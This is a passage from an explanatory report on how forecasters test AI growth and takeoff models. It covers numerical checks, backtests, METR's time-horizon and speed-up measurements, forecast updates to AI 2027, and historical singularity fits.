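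At that speed, an analyst who trusted the larger model could estimate a tail probability of 1 in 1,000 directly from it in about three hours. People usually build reduced models because the detailed ones take too long to run, but that reason hardly applies to AI growth models. A small model like Kwa's is more useful for showing which assumptions produce a result. For example, the conditions for an explosion given above follow from its equations in a few lines, but they would be hard to see in a model with 33 interacting parameters.

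Numerical errors are a bigger obstacle than running time. One of the larger model's authors says its curves look somewhat jagged when progress is very fast, because the time steps are too coarse. Before comparing tail probabilities, the analyst should therefore halve the time step and check that the same runs still pass the threshold.

GATE has a more serious version of this problem. It finds the planner's best decisions by starting with a guess and repeatedly improving it, adjusting about 800 numbers together (five decisions for each of about 160 simulated years). The *GATE* paper warns that this procedure may not settle on an answer at extreme parameter values. Epoch AI advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result changes a lot.

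Discarding failed runs would be risky because they are most common in the region that matters. If 1 percent of runs fail and 0.1 percent of all runs finish with an extreme outcome, the true tail probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. GATE also uses one-year time steps by default, which are too coarse for an event that might take a few months.

### What others have tried

No published study appears to have run such a test on GATE or the AI Futures Model. The nearest work concerns an older model that Tom Davidson developed in 2023. Epoch AI wrote the code and published it as the *Full Takeoff Model*, with a script for exploring the parameters.

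Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises 10,000 random runs of its model, so sampling a detailed growth model is practical. It also ranks the parameters by importance, in what Epoch AI calls a superficial sensitivity analysis. The ranking shows how the model behaves as its inputs change, but not how the results would change if a simpler model left out one of the mechanisms.

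*Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), an outside review, came closer by changing one setting at a time. A much stronger penalty for having many researchers work in parallel delayed the timeline by five years under the model's best-guess settings, but by only two years under aggressive settings, where automation comes sooner. A mechanism's effect can therefore differ between typical and fast runs, so an ablation test for explosions has to use the draws that produce them.

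The available comparisons between GATE and other models cover what the models include rather than their results. Ryan Greenblatt, who spent about three hours reviewing GATE, says it includes considerations that earlier and simpler models left out, and better explains how AI revenue pays for more chip factories. The *GATE* paper invites other researchers to vary its parameters systematically, and notes a shortage of exercises comparing the past performance and predictions of different models. It also warns that varying parameters can't fully address limitations in the model's structure.

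## Can AI growth models be tested against data?

Two models with the same error will give matching results that are both wrong, so a matched-input test can't replace a comparison with real-world data. Forecasters of AI progress have much less historical data than climate scientists, and most of it comes from before AI did any research.

### Why a backtest is hard

In a backtest, the forecaster runs the model from an earlier date, using only information available then, and compares its predictions with what happened. Kwa wanted to backtest his eight-parameter model, but he writes in a note for METR that this is probably not feasible. The model's main effect is automation, and AI automated very little research before 2025.

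By his equations, the effect was small. With labour's exponent at about 0.21, the middle of his ranges, automating 5 percent of research tasks speeds up software progress by only 1 percent. Automating 25 to 50 percent, his estimate for January 2026, speeds it up by 6 to 16 percent. Published estimates of yearly software progress differ by a factor of four, so an effect this small would be undetectable. A backtest that ended in 2024 could check the assumptions about chips but not those about automation, because a model with no automation would pass it equally well.

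Kwa argues that AI's progress since 2025 already rules out some parameter values. Suppose AI could do at most 20 percent of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5 percent a year later. Those two points set a minimum steepness for an S-shaped curve. Kwa estimates that AI would then automate coding before about 2045, which excludes the larger model's slowest scenarios.

The result depends heavily on the earlier figure, which nobody measured. The table extends the curve at a steady pace from 37.5 percent in January 2026.

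| Share automated in January 2025 | Date of 95 percent automation |
|---|---|
| 10% | Early 2028 |
| 20% | End of 2029 |
| 30% | Spring 2036 |

The later figure is also uncertain. Kwa derived it from a coding speed-up of 1.6 on the AI Futures Model's website. One of the model's developers then corrected that speed-up to 1.8.

### Time horizons and trials

METR's time horizon shows how fast AI's coding ability is growing. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the time horizon has been doubling about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven.

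The newest systems are close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of these it has only guesses of how long a person would need. For a later system, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could establish only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours.

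Growth models also have to convert a time horizon into an amount of automation. The AI Futures Project now calls this step a huge weakness of its original method, because it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

A randomised trial avoids that conversion by measuring how much AI speeds people up. Kwa (2026) describes METR's trial from early 2025, which randomly assigned open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but on average it had made them about 20 percent slower. A later METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR considered this an underestimate, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

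By 2026, so many developers were unwilling to work without AI that METR could not run a randomised trial. Such trials give the best evidence of cause and effect, but they become harder to run as AI's effect on developers' work grows.

### What eight times as much code implies

AI companies have other data. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which Anthropic suspects is also somewhat too high.

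Kwa tried to work out how much faster research goes if code output rises eightfold. Let M be the increase in code output and s the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI doesn't help with anything else, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other work is 1, then

research speed-up = M^s

When s is one half, the speed-up is √8, or 2.83. Kwa then varied σ and solved for the coding speed-up that would produce eight times as much code.

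| σ between coding and other research work | Implied speed-up of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The last column hardly changes because researchers shift their time to whatever work is most useful. If other work limits them, they spend less time coding, so only a very large speed-up in coding could explain the extra code. If code can replace other work, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up could explain it.

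A σ of zero is impossible with these figures, because research would then need code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, researchers could at most double the time they spend on everything else, so code output could at most double. Kwa also considers values below 0.5 implausible, since they would require coding to be more than 23 times as fast.

His eight-parameter model assumes a σ of zero between research tasks, which is one reason it never produces a software intelligence explosion. With σ at 0.5, the condition for an explosion becomes 2αv > β. This condition can be met within his ranges, since 2αv can reach 0.47 and β can be as low as 0.3. Data on how programmers spend their day could therefore help settle whether the model allows an explosion.

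This inference assumes the new lines of code are as useful as the old ones. In METR's early trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing by 1.8 to correct for this leaves 4.4 times as much code. In a version of Kwa's model where AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, that gives a research speed-up of 1.8 to 2.1 times.

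Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft, suggested that the true increase in useful code might be only about 2.5-fold. With that figure, the simple formula gives a research speed-up of 1.6. The lower limit on σ disappears, because a σ of 0.3 would require coding to be only about five times as fast. Kwa's central estimate is a speed-up of about 2.5, and he says others at METR disagree with him.

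Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that, outside AI companies, AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. In Kwa's formula, automating a fraction f of the work gives a speed-up of 1/(1 − f). A forecaster using this formula would conclude that AI had automated 64 percent of the work based on coding activity, but 23 percent based on releases. At the pace in Kwa's example, automation takes about two years to rise from 23 to 64 percent.

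For a growth model, releases are a better measure of research results than lines of code, but still an indirect one. If that study's relationship between code and finished output held at Anthropic, eight times as much code would mean about 1.7 times as much finished output.

Epoch AI tries to measure the work in each code change instead of its length. For every change merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex, three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce it without AI. By these estimates, engineers produce more than 24 hours of work on a small but growing share of days. The method partly corrects for long-winded code but not for unneeded code, and it depends on how accurately the AI models judge the work.

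AI progress depends on chips as well as research labour, so even a correct estimate of the speed-up in labour doesn't give the speed-up in progress. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress is proportional to the labour speed-up raised to the power 0.55. Under this formula, a labour speed-up of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress takes a labour speed-up of about 3.5.

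### Measuring progress itself

A more direct method is to check whether AI systems are improving faster than before, since the rate of improvement already reflects any current bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with access to the company's staff and internal data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's news report on the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

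METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On that basis, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), or 1.3 if the figure for all developers is the right one. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The estimate is still a useful test of Kwa's eight-parameter model. With every input at the middle of its range, AI does about 56 percent of research tasks by November 2026 and makes software progress about 1.2 times as fast. A speed-up of 1.7 would require 92 percent automation, or 78 percent with labour's exponent at its maximum. Only runs with nearly the highest starting automation, the steepest curve and the largest exponent reach 1.7. If METR's figure is right and also holds outside Anthropic, the model's speed-up is too small across almost all of its parameter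 space. It isn't possible to tell from the figure which assumption is wrong, because a steeper automation curve and a larger exponent would both increase the speed-up.

Returns to research are harder to check because estimates of software progress differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of 1.5-fold (for small models) to 3-fold a year for the first stage of training, and of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year for the whole process. Outsiders don't know how much computing power companies have used to train models since 2024, and there are no public figures for how much they use to run AI researchers. Tadepalli ranks efficiency progress as the largest source of uncertainty about an explosion. The companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing numbers they already have.

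### How the forecasts changed in 2026

Forecasters can also test a model by recording its predictions and later comparing them with what happened. The AI Futures Project regularly publishes updates to its forecasts, so readers can see which data changed them.

| Update | Forecast | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) | New model |
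| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 or mid-2030 | Time horizons growing faster; Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon an Automated Coder needs |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Data on coding speed-up and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

A Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than an Automated Coder, is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

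In April, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The doubling-time estimates changed largely because of data, while the lower requirement for an Automated Coder was a judgement about what the data meant.

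The August update introduced a simple calculation that doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that the coding speed-up minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. These inputs put the Automated Coder in spring 2028. With a current speed-up of 1.2, the top of the range in METR's later study, the date moves to spring 2029. With the speed-up of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported, it moves to autumn 2027. A large disagreement about today's speed-up therefore changes the date by less than two years, provided that the growth is exponential.

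Forecasts based on time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue all gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident, but the dates moved again less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's assessment implies a speed-up of 1.7 from AI. Even the most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

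They responded by keeping only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the new figure. Among those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the median later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in a typical run that reaches 1.7 in November.

Climate scientists calibrate simple models this way, but the method works only if the model's structure is right. Suppose a forecaster was 90 percent sure of a structure under which the observed speed-up had a 4 percent chance, and thought the speed-up had a 40 percent chance under the alternatives. After the observation, the forecaster should be only 47 percent sure of the structure. The surviving runs can't be used to test the structure, because they all assume it. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in both the parameters and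 the structure, and reached no strong conclusion.

The project also compares events with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario it published in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75 percent. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75 percent, so the choice of average changed the estimate as much as months of new data did. In November, AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario, according to METR's figure.

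### Different curves through the same points

Long before these updates, the writer titotal had criticised the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. That model extrapolated METR's time horizons, and in some versions each doubling took less time than the one before. In 2025, titotal showed that several curves fitted the same measurements but gave very different dates.

The data aren't precise enough to distinguish between such curves. Suppose the time horizon next doubles in five months. If each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the first three take 13.6 months in total, instead of 15 at a constant doubling time. METR would have to detect this difference of about six weeks, but its uncertainty about a single system can span more than a year.

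The two curves differ greatly in the long run. The accelerating curve reaches infinity after 50 months, whatever the time horizon is today. If the time horizon started at one minute instead of four hours, that curve would reach tasks of 125 years only about five months later, compared with 40 months later if doublings stayed equally long. The accelerating forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed 10 percent and hardly at all on what AI can do now.

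In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters said they had never asked readers to trust the model completely and had also used other evidence. They argued that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone" and that their model was still among the best available. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model. His median date for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections and partly because METR found that AI had slowed developers down.

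Their defence is reasonable for a central forecast, since a person guessing without a model also has to assume some curve. But it doesn't answer the objection that the data don't show which curve is right. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had largely conceded this, noting that disagreement over whether the trend accelerates can lead to vastly different predictions. The rapid progress of 2026 doesn't show that titotal was wrong, because no one could have told from the measurements available in 2025 which curve was right.

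### Two tests from economic history

Economists have faced the same problem with much longer records. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a growth model with random shocks to estimates of the world's economic output since 10,000 BCE. In the model, a larger economy grows faster, as in the basic growth equation when returns to research are above 1. The median date at which output in the model became infinite was 2047, though Roodman did not take the infinity literally.

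Twelve thousand years of data contain few independent tests of the curve, so they support it less strongly than their length may suggest. World output has also not kept accelerating since about 1970, which fits the model only as bad luck or a temporary lull.

An older fit of the same kind has already failed. In a 1960 paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted accelerating growth to about two thousand years of world population estimates. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of the paper, as birth rates fell. The curve had fitted the past data well, but falling birth rates had barely affected the world total before then.

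In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus asked what else would have to be true if information technology were about to cause runaway growth. If computers could easily replace labour, for example, capital's share of income should rise steadily and productivity growth should speed up. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

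Tests like these are better than fitting a single curve because each one checks for the effect of a particular mechanism. But Nordhaus's tests measure the whole economy, while a software intelligence explosion could start in one company and affect its research long before it changed national income. A similar test for AI would measure whether each gain in capability speeds up research by more than the previous one did. Cunningham and colleagues thought in September 2026 that it did, although they estimated the gains were still too small to sustain an acceleration.

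### Which parts the data can reach

As of 2026, researchers can measure how quickly companies add chips, roughly how fast AI systems improve and, with wide uncertainty, how much AI speeds up research. Two or more measurements of that speed-up also show how steep the automation curve has been so far. These measurements are enough to reject models that predict much too slow progress, and METR's assessment may already rule them out.

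The probability of an explosion depends on what happens when AI does nearly all the research. Two S-shaped curves can both pass through 20 percent automation in January 2025 and 37.5 percent in January 2026, yet one approaches 100 percent and the other levels off at 90 percent. The table gives the speed-up in research labour for each curve under Kwa's rule, 1/(1 − f), where f is the automated fraction.

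| January | Curve that approaches 100% | Curve that levels off at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2028 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 2030 | 21 | 7.6 |
| 2032 | 116 | 9.5 |
| Limit | Unlimited | 10 |

The two curves are almost identical in 2027, yet only the first can support an explosion on fixed hardware. Other limits are hidden for similar reasons. A shortage of chips for experiments has its full effect only once research labour is abundant, and a minimum training time matters only once everything else is fast. Nobody can observe how far an AI's research taste might exceed the best human's until such a system exists.

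Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR's data suggest that the pace has roughly doubled once, but they can't show whether or when it will double again.

More data will eventually distinguish the two curves, but perhaps too late to serve as a warning. Current estimates of AI's effect on research range from about 1.3 to 4, depending on what researchers measure and whom they ask. With measurements that rough, the difference would become clear only around 2030, when, if the first curve is right, AI would already be doing 95 percent of the research.
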